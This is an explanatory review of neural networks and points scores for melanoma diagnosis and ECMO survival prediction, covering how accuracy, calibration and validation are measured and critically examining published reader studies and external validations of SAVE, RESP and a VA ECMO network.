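# Neural networks for melanoma diagnosis and intensive-care survival: reported accuracy and clinical validation

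## What the models predict and how their accuracy is measured

Neural networks are computer models that adjust their internal numbers to fit examples, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Researchers have trained them to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and since 2017 several groups have reported networks that do this at least as accurately as dermatologists. Since 2020, intensive-care groups have reported networks that predict survival on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), which oxygenates blood outside the body, more accurately than established scores. Related intensive-care models update a patient's risk of deterioration as new readings arrive.

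A melanoma model classifies a case, for example as melanoma or a harmless mole. An ECMO survival model gives the probability that a patient will leave hospital alive, but does not forecast how long the patient will live. A doctor still has to decide whether to cut out a skin lesion, and an intensive-care team whether to start or continue ECMO.

### Two clinical decisions

Melanoma grows from melanocytes, the cells that make skin pigment. *European consensus-based interdisciplinary guideline for melanoma. Part 1*, by Garbe, Amaral and colleagues, attributes about 90% of deaths from skin tumours to melanoma, although more than 85% of melanomas never spread. Many harmless growths resemble it, including ordinary and atypical moles, sun spots and seborrhoeic keratoses (waxy, wart-like growths). Doctors look for asymmetry, an irregular border, several colours, a diameter above 5 mm and change over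 time. They also compare the lesion with the patient's other moles, because one that looks different from the rest is suspicious. The guideline also recommends dermoscopy, which is examining the skin through an illuminated magnifying lens. Most classifiers use images produced by dermoscopy.

All of this can only raise a suspicion of melanoma, and confirming it takes a biopsy, the removal of tissue for a pathologist to examine under a microscope. *Cutaneous melanoma* (Amaral, Ottaviano and colleagues, 2024) recommends removing the whole suspected lesion at full thickness with a narrow rim of normal skin, and NHS Scotland's *diagnosis and prognostic indicators* sets that rim at 2 mm. A false alarm therefore leads to a small operation and a scar, while a missed melanoma is left to grow. Studies usually use the pathologist's report as the reference standard, the finding they take as the truth.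 It is a good standard but can be wrong, because melanoma can be hard to diagnose under the microscope too, as Garbe and colleagues warn.

The ECMO decision is harder to check. The circuit drains blood from a large vein, removes carbon dioxide, adds oxygen, warms the blood and pumps it back. *Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation (ECMO)* (Rabah and Rabah, 2022) explains that this lets the heart and lungs rest and heal. In venovenous (VV) ECMO, the blood returns to a vein, so the machine supports only the lungs and the patient's heart must still pump the blood. In venoarterial (VA) ECMO, the blood returns to an artery, and the machine supports the heart as well.

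Teams use VV ECMO when blood oxygen stays dangerously low despite the best use of a ventilator, including a period with the patient lying face down. *Guideline-based management of acute respiratory failure and acute respiratory distress syndrome* lists this among the usual criteria set by the Extracorporeal Life Support Organization (ELSO), which also keeps the international registry of ECMO patients. Teams use VA ECMO when the heart cannot maintain circulation. According to *Scoping review of contemporary adult venoarterial extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (VA ECMO)*, the signs ELSO lists include a systolic blood pressure below 90 mmHg and very low urine output. During treatment, the team must keep reassessing whether the organs are recovering, whether a transplant or an implanted pump is possible, and whether to stop.

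Shah and Said (2021), in *Extracorporeal Support Prognostication*, point out that starting ECMO too early or too late may do harm, and that survival scores do not determine when to start. Most of the scores they reviewed use data from before ECMO to predict death afterwards, so they largely reflect how sick the patient already is. A cardiac arrest before ECMO, for example, lowers the chance of survival both with and without it. A team deciding whether to start ECMO needs to know the difference between those two chances, but a model trained on ECMO patients estimates only the chance with it. A patient with a 30% chance of survival on ECMO and 5% without it has more to gain than one with 60% and 50%, even though the second patient is more likely to survive on ECMO.

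### How the networks learn

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of pixels, each with a number for red, green and blue. A convolutional network passes filters over this grid. Each filter is a small block of numbers, called weights, often three pixels by three. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. A filter with negative weights on the left and positive ones on the right gives a large sum wherever a dark patch meets a lighter one to its right, so its output is a map of such edges. Many further layers each apply filters to the maps from the previous layer, combining edges into dots and streaks and then into larger patterns of pigment. A final layer reduces the last maps to a number between 0 and 1 for each category, which developers interpret as a probability.

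The filters are learned rather than designed by hand. They start as random numbers, or as the filters of a network already trained to classify everyday photographs, and training then adjusts them as follows.

1. The network processes a labelled image, say a melanoma that a pathologist has confirmed, and produces a probability for each label.
2. A loss function turns the error into a number. The usual choice is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability on the correct label: an output of 0.9 costs 0.11, and an output of 0.1 costs 2.30.
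3. The training program calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss.
4. It nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to more images, usually in batches and for many passes through the collection.

The network learns whatever image features correlate with the melanoma label, because training gives it no definition of melanoma. If doctors tended to place a ruler beside suspicious lesions, using the ruler to predict melanoma will help lower the training loss.

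A survival model can learn in the same way from a table. Each row is a patient, labelled by whether they left hospital alive, and the columns hold measurements such as age, blood pressure, lactate, creatinine and hours on a ventilator. The developers put the columns on a common scale, turn categories such as the diagnosis into zeros and ones, and fill in or flag missing values. Each unit in the first hidden layer takes a weighted sum of all the inputs, rather than sliding a filter across them, because neighbouring columns have no spatial relation. It then passes the sum through a simple function, commonly one that turns negative sums into zero. Later layers do the same with the previous layer's outputs, and the last unit converts its sum *z* into a probability by the formula 1/(1 + e^−*z*).

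Without the hidden layers this would be logistic regression, a standard statistical method, in which a given rise in lactate shifts the sum by the same amount in every patient. With them, the effect of lactate can depend on age or diagnosis. This flexibility is a disadvantage when data are few. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, name neural networks among the very flexible methods prone to overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the development data along with the real ones. An overfitted model ranks new patients less accurately, and it predicts risks that are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients.

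### Measures of accuracy

The classifier outputs a probability, so someone has to choose a threshold at or above which a lesion counts as suspicious and below which it counts as clear. Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the classifier flags as suspicious, and specificity is the share of harmless lesions that it clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity. For a patient whose lesion is flagged, the positive predictive value is the probability that the lesion is melanoma. It depends heavily on how common melanoma is among the lesions tested.

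Take 10,000 lesions and a classifier with 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity:

| | 20% are melanomas | 1% are melanomas |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas flagged | 1,700 of 2,000 | 85 of 100 |
| Melanomas missed | 300 | 15 |
| Harmless lesions flagged | 1,600 of 8,000 | 1,980 of 9,900 |
| All alarms | 3,300 | 2,065 |
| Positive predictive value | 52% | 4% |

The classifier is the same in both columns. Melanomas might make up 20% of the lesions in a set of images that researchers assembled for a test, and 1% in a clinic that checks anyone who comes in. Accuracy, the share of all lesions classified correctly, is not useful here because the classifier scores about 80% in the right-hand column, while a rule that called every lesion benign would score 99%.

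Where to set the threshold is a medical question. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) base it on how many needless operations a doctor would accept for each cancer removed, using surgery for ovarian tumours as their example. A doctor who would accept up to nine should operate when the risk of cancer is at least 10%, and one who would accept 19 should operate when it is at least 5%. Van Calster and colleagues object to the common practice of choosing the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, because it treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad.

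The same reasoning gives a measure of usefulness called net benefit, which is the number of cancers found minus the false alarms, weighted at the chosen exchange rate. If 19 false alarms offset one cancer found, the classifier in the 1% column scores 85 − 1,980/19, or about −19 per 10,000 lesions. Excising whatever it flags would therefore be worse than excising nothing, which scores zero. In the 20% column it scores 1,616, only slightly more than the 1,579 for excising every lesion without a classifier.

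The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) doesn't depend on choosing a single threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals the probability that the model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives two melanomas risks of 60% and 30%, and two harmless moles risks of 40% and 10%. It ranks the melanoma above the mole in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Halving every risk leaves the ranking unchanged, so the AUC is still 0.75.

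Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, and halving the predicted risks destroys it. If a well-calibrated model gives 1,000 patients a risk of 40%, about 400 of them will have the event. Halving the risks lowers the predicted number to 200, but about 400 patients still have the event. A team that intervenes only when the risk is at least 25% would then intervene for none of the 1,000. The crudest check of calibration compares the average prediction with the overall event rate. A finer check is the calibration slope, which is 1 when the spread of the predicted risks is right and below 1 when they are too extreme. The best check is a curve of observed against predicted risk, but it needs many patients. In 2019 Van Calster and colleagues cited a suggested minimum of 200 with the event and 200 without.

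Specialists disagree about how far to trust AUC when one outcome is rare. Shah and Said call it a folly to rely on AUC alone in such data, and want positive predictive value and sensitivity considered as well. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues agree that AUC is incomplete but do not consider it misleading, because it is meant to measure only ranking. They also note that the usual alternative, the area under a curve of positive predictive value against sensitivity, changes with prevalence and does not directly count patients correctly identified as not having the outcome. Van Calster and colleagues have the stronger argument about what AUC means. Both groups want studies to report more than AUC, and no AUC value is enough to show that a model is fit for use.

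### From stored data to a randomised trial

A model usually scores better on the cases it was trained on than on new ones. Internal validation therefore tests it on held-out cases from the same data, to check whether the patterns it learned extend beyond its training examples. Many developers split their data at random into a training part and a test part. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) generally advise against this, because with few patients both parts become too small, and keeping each patient in only one part doesn't make the two parts independent. They prefer methods that reuse all the data, such as cross-validation, which holds out each portion in turn. With any of these methods, the test cases share the hospitals, cameras and recording habits of the training cases.

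Temporal validation uses later cases from the same source. It shows whether the model stays accurate as treatments and referral patterns change, but not how it would perform elsewhere. External validation uses cases from institutions that supplied no development data. Some statisticians also count later patients from the same hospital as external, so the term's meaning varies between papers. Accuracy can drop in external validation because, for example, the new patients are more alike and therefore harder to rank, the laboratory uses a different assay, or the clinic uses a different camera.

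A model that performs well in one new hospital may not do so elsewhere or later. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue that a single external test measures performance only in one place and period. They call for tests at many sites, followed by monitoring.

None of these tests requires a clinician. In a reader study, clinicians and the model assess the same stored cases to compare how well they classify them. The comparison is only partly fair, because a dermatologist in a clinic can touch the lesion, ask whether it has changed and look at the patient's other moles, but may have none of this information when assessing a case on a screen. Researchers also choose the cases, often including a much higher proportion of melanomas than a clinic sees and leaving out blurred or awkward pictures. This can cause selection bias,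 the distortion that arises when the choice of cases is related to the outcome.

A prospective study enrols patients as they arrive, under a plan fixed beforehand. It therefore includes the clinic's actual mix of lesions or patients, and it records unusable images and missing blood results. Such a study can establish how accurate the model is in practice. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether using the model helps patients, because clinicians may ignore a correct output or follow a wrong one. A randomised trial tests this directly by randomly assigning patients, clinicians or hospitals to work with or without the model, then comparing what happens to the patients. Even a clear result shows the effect only for the version of the model and the kind of hospital in the trial, and a trial that counts missed melanomas or deaths may need a very large number of patients.

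### Why diagnosis and prognosis behave differently

When a model is used at a new hospital with different patients, the effect on its accuracy depends on what it predicts. Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, distinguishes two directions of inference. Diagnosis runs from effect to cause, since the melanoma is already there and produces the appearance in the image. If a new clinic has a lower proportion of melanomas but each kind of lesion looks as it did before, sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same while calibration fails. The table of 10,000 lesions is an example. Prognosis runs from cause to effect, from the patient's present state to survival. If a new hospital has a different mix of ages and illnesses, but patients with the same characteristics fare the same in both places, a well-calibrated model stays calibrated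 and its AUC changes.

The argument is sound if its assumptions hold, but they are hard to meet. Harmless lesions vary, and a family doctor sees a different mix of them from a specialist, so specificity can change along with prevalence. Survival on ECMO depends on the centre's skill and practices as well as on the patient. Van Amsterdam checked the theory against 342 published heart-disease models, but only 11 were diagnostic, so the diagnostic half of the theory has had little testing. In 2023 Van Calster and colleagues judged that, in practice, calibration usually varies more than discrimination across places and years, and their examples included prognostic models.

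A second difference is how a study determines whether the model was right. A pathologist can examine a lesion within days, and the classifier's output does not change the tissue, although it can affect which lesions reach the pathologist. If a lesion is left in place, there is no tissue diagnosis, so researchers must rely on follow-up or expert opinion. Survival predictions are harder to score because they can change a patient's treatment, which in turn affects the outcome being predicted.

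*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical cancer centre that reserves palliative radiotherapy for patients with the best predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours no longer receive it because the model predicts they will die early, even though fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. Without the treatment that would have helped them, these patients die sooner, which makes the model's predictions appear correct.

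The same thing could happen with ECMO, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model forecasts 60% survival on ECMO for 100 patients and 30% for another 100, and both forecasts are correct, so 60 and 30 survive. The AUC is 0.65. The hospital then decides to offer ECMO only to patients with a forecast above 50%. Without it, 5 of the 100 patients with the low forecast survive. Twenty-five more people have died, but the AUC has risen to 0.81 because patients with a low forecast now die more often. A calibration check would reveal the error, with 30 survivors predicted and 5 observed, but only if it included the patients who went without ECMO, and a registry of ECMO patients does not contain them.

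Effective treatment can also lower a model's measured accuracy once it is in use. When an intensive-care warning leads to prompt treatment that prevents the predicted event, the warning counts as a false alarm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that a hospital that monitors only accuracy might therefore withdraw a model that helps patients.

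## From 2014: ECMO survival scores and a first neural network

A survival score gives each of a few measurements a fixed number of points and converts the total into a chance of survival. ECMO teams wanted such scores because the treatment is scarce and expensive, and about half of the patients die. According to ELSO's figures for US adults, quoted in *Scoping review of contemporary adult venoarterial extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (VA ECMO)*, 59% of patients on VV ECMO and 46% on VA ECMO survive at least until the team disconnects them or transfers them to another hospital. The figure is 30% when the team starts ECMO during resuscitation from a cardiac arrest. The treatment needs specialist staff around the clock and can itself cause a stroke or the loss of a limb. Giordano, Francavilla and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive models in extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO)*, add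 that hospitals have run short of machines and trained staff.

### How RESP and SAVE turn measurements into points

Matthieu Schmidt and colleagues used the ELSO registry to derive the two best-known scores. The Respiratory ECMO Survival Prediction score (RESP), published in 2014, is for adults with lung failure. It uses 12 variables, and its AUC was 0.74 in registry patients treated between 2000 and 2012. Scores range from −22 to 15 and are grouped into five risk classes. About 67% of patients in the fourth class (−5 to −2) die, according to *Contraindications to the Initiation of Veno-Venous ECMO for Severe Acute Respiratory Failure*.

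The Survival After Veno-Arterial ECMO score (SAVE) followed a year later, for patients whose hearts were failing despite other treatment. Schmidt, Burrell and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting survival after ECMO for refractory cardiogenic shock*, took 3,846 such patients from the registry, of whom 1,601 (42%) left hospital alive. They used logistic regression, which fits an equation of the form

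ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Here *p* is the chance of survival and each *x* is a fact about the patient, such as 1 for a cardiac arrest before ECMO and 0 for none. Fitting sets the weights *b* to the values that make the recorded survivals and deaths most probable. Schmidt and colleagues combined this fitting with bootstrapping, which repeats the analysis on many random resamples of the same patients to find which factors matter consistently. Developers of such scores usually divide the weights by a common unit and round them to whole numbers so doctors can add them up.

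Take an invented patient, a 55-year-old in shock after a heart attack:

| Finding before ECMO | SAVE points |
|---|---|
| Heart attack as the cause of shock | 0 |
| Age 55 | +3 |
| Weight 80 kg | +2 |
| Acute kidney failure | −3 |
| No liver, brain or chronic kidney failure | 0 |
| 12 hours on a ventilator | −2 |
| Peak ventilator pressure 24 cmH₂O | 0 |
| No cardiac arrest | 0 |
| Diastolic blood pressure 50 mmHg | +3 |
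| Systolic only 18 mmHg higher | −2 |
| Blood bicarbonate 18 mmol/L | 0 |
| Constant, added for everyone | −6 |
| **Total** | **−5** |

A total of −5 falls in class IV, where 30% of the registry patients survived. At 52, the same patient would get one more point for age and move into class III, where 42% survived. Most of that difference comes from grouping the scores into classes, since the underlying curve gives about a one-in-three chance of survival at either score.

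SAVE's AUC in the registry was 0.68 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.71), so it ranked the survivor higher in only about two-thirds of pairs of one survivor and one patient who died.

### SAVE at other hospitals

Schmidt and colleagues also tested SAVE on 161 Australian patients, where the AUC rose to 0.90 (0.85 to 0.95). A model rarely performs so much better on new patients than on those used to develop it.

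The SAVE score did less well in Toronto. Amin, Lombardi and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Survival After VA-ECMO for Refractory Cardiogenic Shock*, scored 120 patients treated between 2011 and 2018 and found an AUC of 0.77. The predicted survival rates were much too low. In class III, 78% of patients survived, compared with 42% in the registry, and in class IV, 61% survived, compared with 30%. Applying the registry rates to all the Toronto patients gives about 33 survivors, but 54 survived. Amin and colleagues warned that a team relying on SAVE might refuse ECMO to people who would have lived.

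The most recent AUC for SAVE is also the lowest, at 0.578 among 101 patients. It comes from *Integrating bibliometric analysis and external validation of the SAVE score in VA-ECMO* (Zhang and Wan, 2026), which used MIMIC-IV, a public database of intensive-care records from one US hospital. SAVE's predictions were also poorly calibrated. ENCOURAGE, a score designed for ECMO after a heart attack, had an AUC of 0.716 in the same patients.

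Chance explains part of this spread. With so few patients, the interval around 0.578 runs from 0.46 (worse than guessing) to 0.70. But the whole interval is below the Australian one, so something else must differ between the hospitals.

One possible explanation is the range of patients. Suppose SAVE's survival rates for each risk class hold exactly in two imaginary hospitals. The first treats 100 patients from the best class, of whom 75 survive, and 100 from the worst, of whom 18 survive. Ranking them by class gives an AUC of 0.79. The second treats 100 patients from class II, of whom 58 survive, and 100 from class III, of whom 42 survive, which gives an AUC of 0.58. The score is perfectly calibrated in both hospitals, but its AUC is lower in the second because the patients' risks are more similar.

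Even the first hospital's extreme mix gives well under 0.90, so SAVE's points were probably more informative in the Australian patients than in the registry. Shah and Said note that these patients came from a single hospital with strict protocols, higher survival and a different mix of diagnoses. Consistent care would remove some of the variation that SAVE cannot measure. They also note that the hospital contributed to the registry, so some patients may have been in both groups. The overlap can't have mattered much, because the 161 Australian patients equal only 4% of the registry's 3,846.

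Differences in record-keeping may matter more. The registry had complete physiological data for only 23% of the patients used to develop SAVE, compared with 93% in Toronto. It recorded acute liver failure in 5% of those patients and acute kidney failure in 14%, compared with 74% and 64% in Toronto. Amin and colleagues conclude that their patients were sicker. But some of the gap probably arose because they looked up each patient's blood results, whereas a registry patient with no recorded liver test could be counted as not having liver failure. If so, Toronto patients scored lower than similar registry patients, and SAVE underestimated their chances of survival.

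Amin and colleagues offer other explanations for the good survival in Toronto. The hospital treats more than 30 ECMO patients a year, and busy centres tend to have lower mortality. They also suggest that treating many patients whose newly transplanted hearts had failed helped, because this group usually does well. Their own data do not support this, since only 7 of the 19 patients in that group survived. Counting patients transferred to another hospital as survivors may also have raised the survival rate a little.

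SAVE also leaves out lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Among the MIMIC-IV patients, the median lactate at admission was 8.1 mmol/L in those who died and 3.9 mmol/L in those who survived. ENCOURAGE includes lactate, which may be why it did better in these patients.

RESP's reported AUC has also been lower in later studies. Giordano and colleagues list an AUC of 0.92 from its first external validation. *External validation of scores proposed for estimation of survival probability of patients*, a later study of 51 ECMO patients, found 0.81 among those on VV ECMO. *Pre-ECMO characteristics, organ dysfunction and exploratory mortality prediction in COVID-19 versus non-COVID-19* (2026) reports 0.73 for 229 patients without COVID-19 and 0.60 for 147 patients with it, although some of the score's inputs were missing. The data used to develop RESP included no COVID-19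 patients.

In *Validation of Prognostic Scores in Extracorporeal Life Support*, Fisser, Rincon-Gutierrez and colleagues (2021) tested both scores at five experienced European centres. In 329 VV patients, no score had an AUC above 0.66. In 300 VA patients, two general intensive-care scores, SAPS II and APACHE II, had higher AUCs than SAVE, at 0.73 and 0.72. Many of the VA patients had septic shock or a cardiac arrest that had not responded to resuscitation, and Schmidt and colleagues had not designed SAVE for patients put on ECMO during resuscitation.

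### What systematic reviews found

By 2022 researchers had published dozens of ECMO scores. Giordano and colleagues found 26 from the previous decade, built on between 60 and 4,557 patients, and recorded an AUC from external validation for only six. In *Prognostic models for mortality risk in patients requiring ECMO*, Pladet, Barten and colleagues (2023) searched more broadly and found 58 models, of which 14 had any external validation. When they pooled the external validations of the most studied scores, SAVE and RESP had average AUCs between 0.66 and 0.70, about the same as general intensive-care scores. SAVE's AUC of 0.68 in the registry was therefore closer to its usual performance than the 0.90 from Australia.

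SAVE's calibration errors varied in direction as well as size. Across the pooled studies, more patients tended to die than SAVE predicted, but in Toronto and the five European centres fewer did, so no single correction would fix the score everywhere. Pladet and colleagues checked whether region, age, diagnosis or the share of cardiac arrests explained the variation and found no clear association, but they had few studies.

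Both reviews used PROBAST, a checklist for flaws that can make a prediction model look more accurate than it is. Pladet and colleagues rated 57 of the 58 models at high risk of bias. The exception was PREDICT VA-ECMO, which uses blood tests from the first hours on the machine. The main reason for the high ratings was small samples. Only four models had at least ten deaths or survivals for every variable their developers considered, and with fewer, a model easily overfits. Giordano and colleagues were stricter and rated none of their 26 scores, including PREDICT VA-ECMO, at low risk. A high-risk rating gives good reason to doubt the AUC a score's developers reported, though it does not prove that the score fails.

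All 58 models came from patients already on ECMO, including several models meant to guide the decision to start it. Adding more such patients would not solve the problem of deciding whom to treat. Pladet and colleagues propose building models on everyone eligible, with or without ECMO, and including treatment as a variable. Such a model could estimate the difference ECMO makes, provided that researchers could account for why doctors treated some patients and not others.

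ELSO helped develop both scores and offers them to clinicians and researchers, but its *ECMO Outcome Prediction Scores* advises against using them to select patients for ECMO or to manage individual patients on it. Fisser and colleagues also discourage using scores to decide who receives ECMO. The scoping review, however, considers SAVE the most promising tool for selecting VA patients, except those connected during resuscitation or after heart surgery. Its case relies partly on the Australian result and on data from treated patients alone, so ELSO's position fits the evidence better. The scores remain useful for describing how sick a group of patients was, one of SAVE's original aims, although the Toronto data suggest that comparisons between groups also depend on how hospitals keep records. Researchers did not compare the scores with bedside clinicians' forecasts until later.

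### A neural network for VA ECMO

Nearly all these scores came from some form of regression. Ayers, Wood and colleagues (2020) developed the only deep neural network among Giordano and colleagues' 26, in *Predicting Survival After Extracorporeal Membrane Oxygenation by Using Machine Learning*. They reviewed 282 adults treated with VA ECMO at one hospital between May 2011 and October 2018, of whom 117 (41%) survived to discharge. They derived 270 summary variables per patient from 1.96 million laboratory values, using only results from the first 48 hours on ECMO. They then estimated each variable's importance and reduced the number of variables. Lactate, age, bilirubin and creatinine were among the most important.

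Ayers and colleagues trained the network on 70% of the patients, checked it during development on another 15%, and tested it on the remaining 15%. In the final test, the network classified 82% of patients correctly and had an AUC of 0.92, significantly higher than SAVE's 0.65 (*P* = 0.01).

The test set was 15% of the 282 patients, or about 42 people. For an accuracy of 82% in a group that size, the 95% interval is roughly 68% to 91%. Predicting death for everyone would have been right about 59% of the time, so the network had learned something useful, but the test was too small to show how much. The training data were also limited, because variables had to be chosen from 270 candidates using only about 197 patients, some 80 of whom survived. Reducing the number of variables lowers the risk of overfitting but doesn't remove it.

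The comparison with SAVE was also uneven, because SAVE uses only what doctors know before ECMO starts. The network had two days of later blood tests, including lactate, which can show whether the circulation is recovering. A fair test of the neural network as a method would have compared it with a logistic regression using the same 48 hours of results. PREDICT VA-ECMO, a regression that uses pH, lactate and bicarbonate from the first 12 hours, comes close to such a comparison. Its AUC was 0.84 in its developers' own patients and 0.73 in outside ones. Much of the network's lead over SAVE may therefore have come from later data, and the network's AUC could well fall at a second hospital too.

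Patients who die before the 48 hours end complicate any model of this kind. Suppose 100 people start VA ECMO, 20 die in the first two days and 41 survive to discharge. If researchers exclude the 20 early deaths, the survival rate rises from 41% to 51% (41 of 80). A forecast based on those 80 patients is too optimistic for someone who has just started ECMO.

Excluding early deaths can also lower SAVE's measured accuracy. For example, if 29 of the 41 survivors were among the 50 patients with the higher SAVE scores and 12 were among the 50 with the lower scores, the AUC would be 0.68. If all 20 early deaths were in the lower half, removing them would reduce the AUC to 0.58, because it would no longer count patients whose low scores had correctly indicated a high risk of death. But including these patients means using blood tests from the last hours of life, when death is easy to predict and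 the forecast has little use.

The network needs 48 hours of results from a patient already on ECMO, so it cannot help a team decide whether to start. It might help them decide whether to continue, but it would first need testing on patients from other hospitals. Ayers and colleagues described their study as a proof of concept and asked for data from several institutions. Later networks used such data from the ELSO registry.

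## From 2017: image classifiers against dermatologists

Ayers and colleagues compared their ECMO network with a points score. Developers of melanoma classifiers could compare their networks with specialists, because any number of doctors can assess the same stored image. The claim that networks recognise melanoma as well as dermatologists do rests on reader studies published from 2017 to 2019. Newer designs have since overtaken the networks tested in those studies.

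### The first panel

Before 2017, most programs for classifying skin lesions had been trained on fewer than a thousand images. For *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) assembled 129,450 images covering 2,032 skin diseases from Stanford's hospital and 18 online collections. Of these, 3,374 were dermoscopic and the rest were ordinary photographs. They took Inception v3, a Google network already trained on 1.28 million everyday pictures, replaced its last layer and retrained the whole network on the skin images.

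Esteva and colleagues trained the network on 757 narrow disease classes, such as melanoma without the usual pigment, instead of training it to choose directly between benign and malignant. The program finds the probability of a broader category by adding up the probabilities of the classes within it. If three subtypes of melanoma get probabilities of 25%, 20% and 10%, the program gives the lesion a 55% probability of being melanoma, even though no single subtype is likely. In an internal test with nine broad categories, training on narrow classes raised accuracy from 48.9% to 55.4%. Two dermatologists scored 53.3% and 55.0% on a sample of the same images. Esteva and colleagues called this test inconclusive because many of the labels were other dermatologists' opinions, not confirmed by biopsy.

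The main comparison included only lesions with a biopsy result. In one test, 22 board-certified dermatologists judged 130 photographs, of 33 melanomas and 97 harmless moles. In another, 21 judged 111 dermoscopic images, 71 of which showed melanomas. In a third, 25 judged images of other skin cancers and seborrhoeic keratoses. The dermatologists saw only the images, and for each they said whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion or reassure the patient. The network did better than most of the dermatologists, and its AUC was above 0.91 in every test.

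The pictures were clearer than a clinic's would be. Esteva and colleagues had removed blurred and distant shots from the test images, and a dermatologist outside the panel then removed any with too little detail for a human reader. Melanomas were also overrepresented, making up 64% of the dermoscopic images shown to the panel but only 9% of the 1,010 from which those images were drawn. On the full sets, the network's AUC changed by less than 0.03, so using the smaller samples had not inflated it much.

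*Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* (2019) states that nobody could reproduce the result of Esteva and colleagues because the data were not public. This is partly right. Esteva and colleagues direct readers to two image archives for the test images, but the training data are restricted, so another group could not rebuild the same network.

### Comparing a curve with a panel of readers

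A network's AUC is the area under a curve that plots its sensitivity and specificity at every threshold. A dermatologist who answers only "biopsy" or "reassure" has one sensitivity and one specificity, and so appears as a single point on the same graph. If that point lies below the curve, the network can match the dermatologist's sensitivity with fewer false alarms at some threshold. But at that threshold the network may not outperform another dermatologist, and a clinic has to choose one threshold for all its patients.

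Many studies average the dermatologists' results. *What is AI?*, a 2020 review, explains that researchers can then fix the network's sensitivity at the dermatologists' mean and compare specificities, or fix specificity and compare sensitivities. In practice, they find the threshold at which the network flags the same share of melanomas as the average dermatologist, then count how many harmless lesions it clears at that threshold.

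Averaging the dermatologists' results puts them at a disadvantage, because the network's ROC curve bends outwards. For example, two dermatologists could be exactly as good as the network but differ in caution. One has a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 40%, the other 80% and 83%, and both points lie on the network's curve. Their average sensitivity is 89% and their average specificity is about 62%. At 89% sensitivity, a typical smooth curve through the two points has a specificity of about 72%, so the network's specificity appears about ten percentage points higher even though the dermatologists are equally skilled.

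### 58 dermatologists and 100 difficult lesions

For *Man against machine* (2018), Holger Haenssle's group in Heidelberg trained Inception v4, a later Google network, on dermoscopic images labelled with their diagnoses. Haenssle said in a press release carried by Medical Xpress (2018) that there were more than 100,000 of these images. The group set aside 300 images from the Heidelberg library that the network had never processed, and picked 100 of the most difficult to test the dermatologists.

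The panel had 58 dermatologists from 17 countries. According to ecancer's *AI surpasses dermatologists at diagnosing skin cancer*, 30 had more than five years' experience of dermoscopy, 11 had two to five years and 17 had less than two. In the first stage they saw the dermoscopic image alone and decided whether it showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Their mean sensitivity was 86.6% and their mean specificity 71.3%. At the same sensitivity, the network's specificity was 82.5%. Among 1,000 harmless moles like these, the network would raise 175 false alarms and the dermatologists 287. At the dermatologists' specificity of 71.3%, the network found 95% of the melanomas.

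*Man against machine* also gives an AUC of 0.86 for the network and 0.79 for the dermatologists, but these are different quantities. The dermatologists' figure is the average of their sensitivity and specificity. The network's average at the matched point is 0.85, so the mismatch adds little to the gap.

Averaging the dermatologists' results matters more. Their specificities had a standard deviation of 11 points and their sensitivities 9. If the dermatologists were all equally skilled and differed only in caution, averaging results this spread out would by itself produce a gap of roughly 4 points between the network and the panel. The observed gap was 11 points, so the network probably had an advantage on these images, though a smaller one than the headline figures suggest.

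### Larger panels in Germany

Developers had no public set of images with dermatologists' answers attached, so each group tested its network on different pictures. Brinker, Hekler and colleagues created one in *Comparing artificial intelligence algorithms to 157 German dermatologists* (2019). They invited doctors from 12 German university hospitals to judge 100 dermoscopic images, 100 ordinary close-up photographs, or both. After removing careless and duplicate responses, they had 157 readers for the dermoscopic images and 145 for the photographs. Many were still in training, including 56% of those who judged the dermoscopic images. The readers answered the same question as in Esteva's study, without knowing that each set contained 20 melanomas and 80 harmless moles.

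Biopsies had confirmed all the melanomas, but not all the moles. In the dermoscopic set, experts had labelled 51 of the 80 moles by agreement from the image alone, and in the photographs all 80 were labelled harmless on expert opinion. Moles labelled in these ways tend to look harmless, which makes the test easier for both the network and the doctors.

In *A convolutional neural network trained with dermoscopic images*, Brinker, Hekler and colleagues (2019) then ran the photograph test on a network trained on 12,378 public dermoscopic images. The 145 readers had a mean sensitivity of 89.4% and specificity of 64.4%. At that sensitivity, the network's mean specificity was 68.2%. The attending physicians on the panel were more cautious, with a sensitivity of 92.8% and a specificity of 57.7%. At their sensitivity, the network's specificity was 61.1%. Both gaps are about three moles out of 80,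 and averaging the readers could explain either one. The result is best read as a draw, which is still notable because the network had never trained on ordinary photographs.

The dermoscopic test, reported in the companion paper *Deep learning outperformed 136 of 157 dermatologists*, was much more one-sided. The dermatologists' mean sensitivity was 74.1% and their mean specificity was 60.0%. According to the systematic review *Analysis of Artificial Intelligence-Based Approaches Applied to Non-Invasive Imaging*, the network had a specificity of 86.5% at the dermatologists' sensitivity, and a sensitivity of 87.5% at their specificity.

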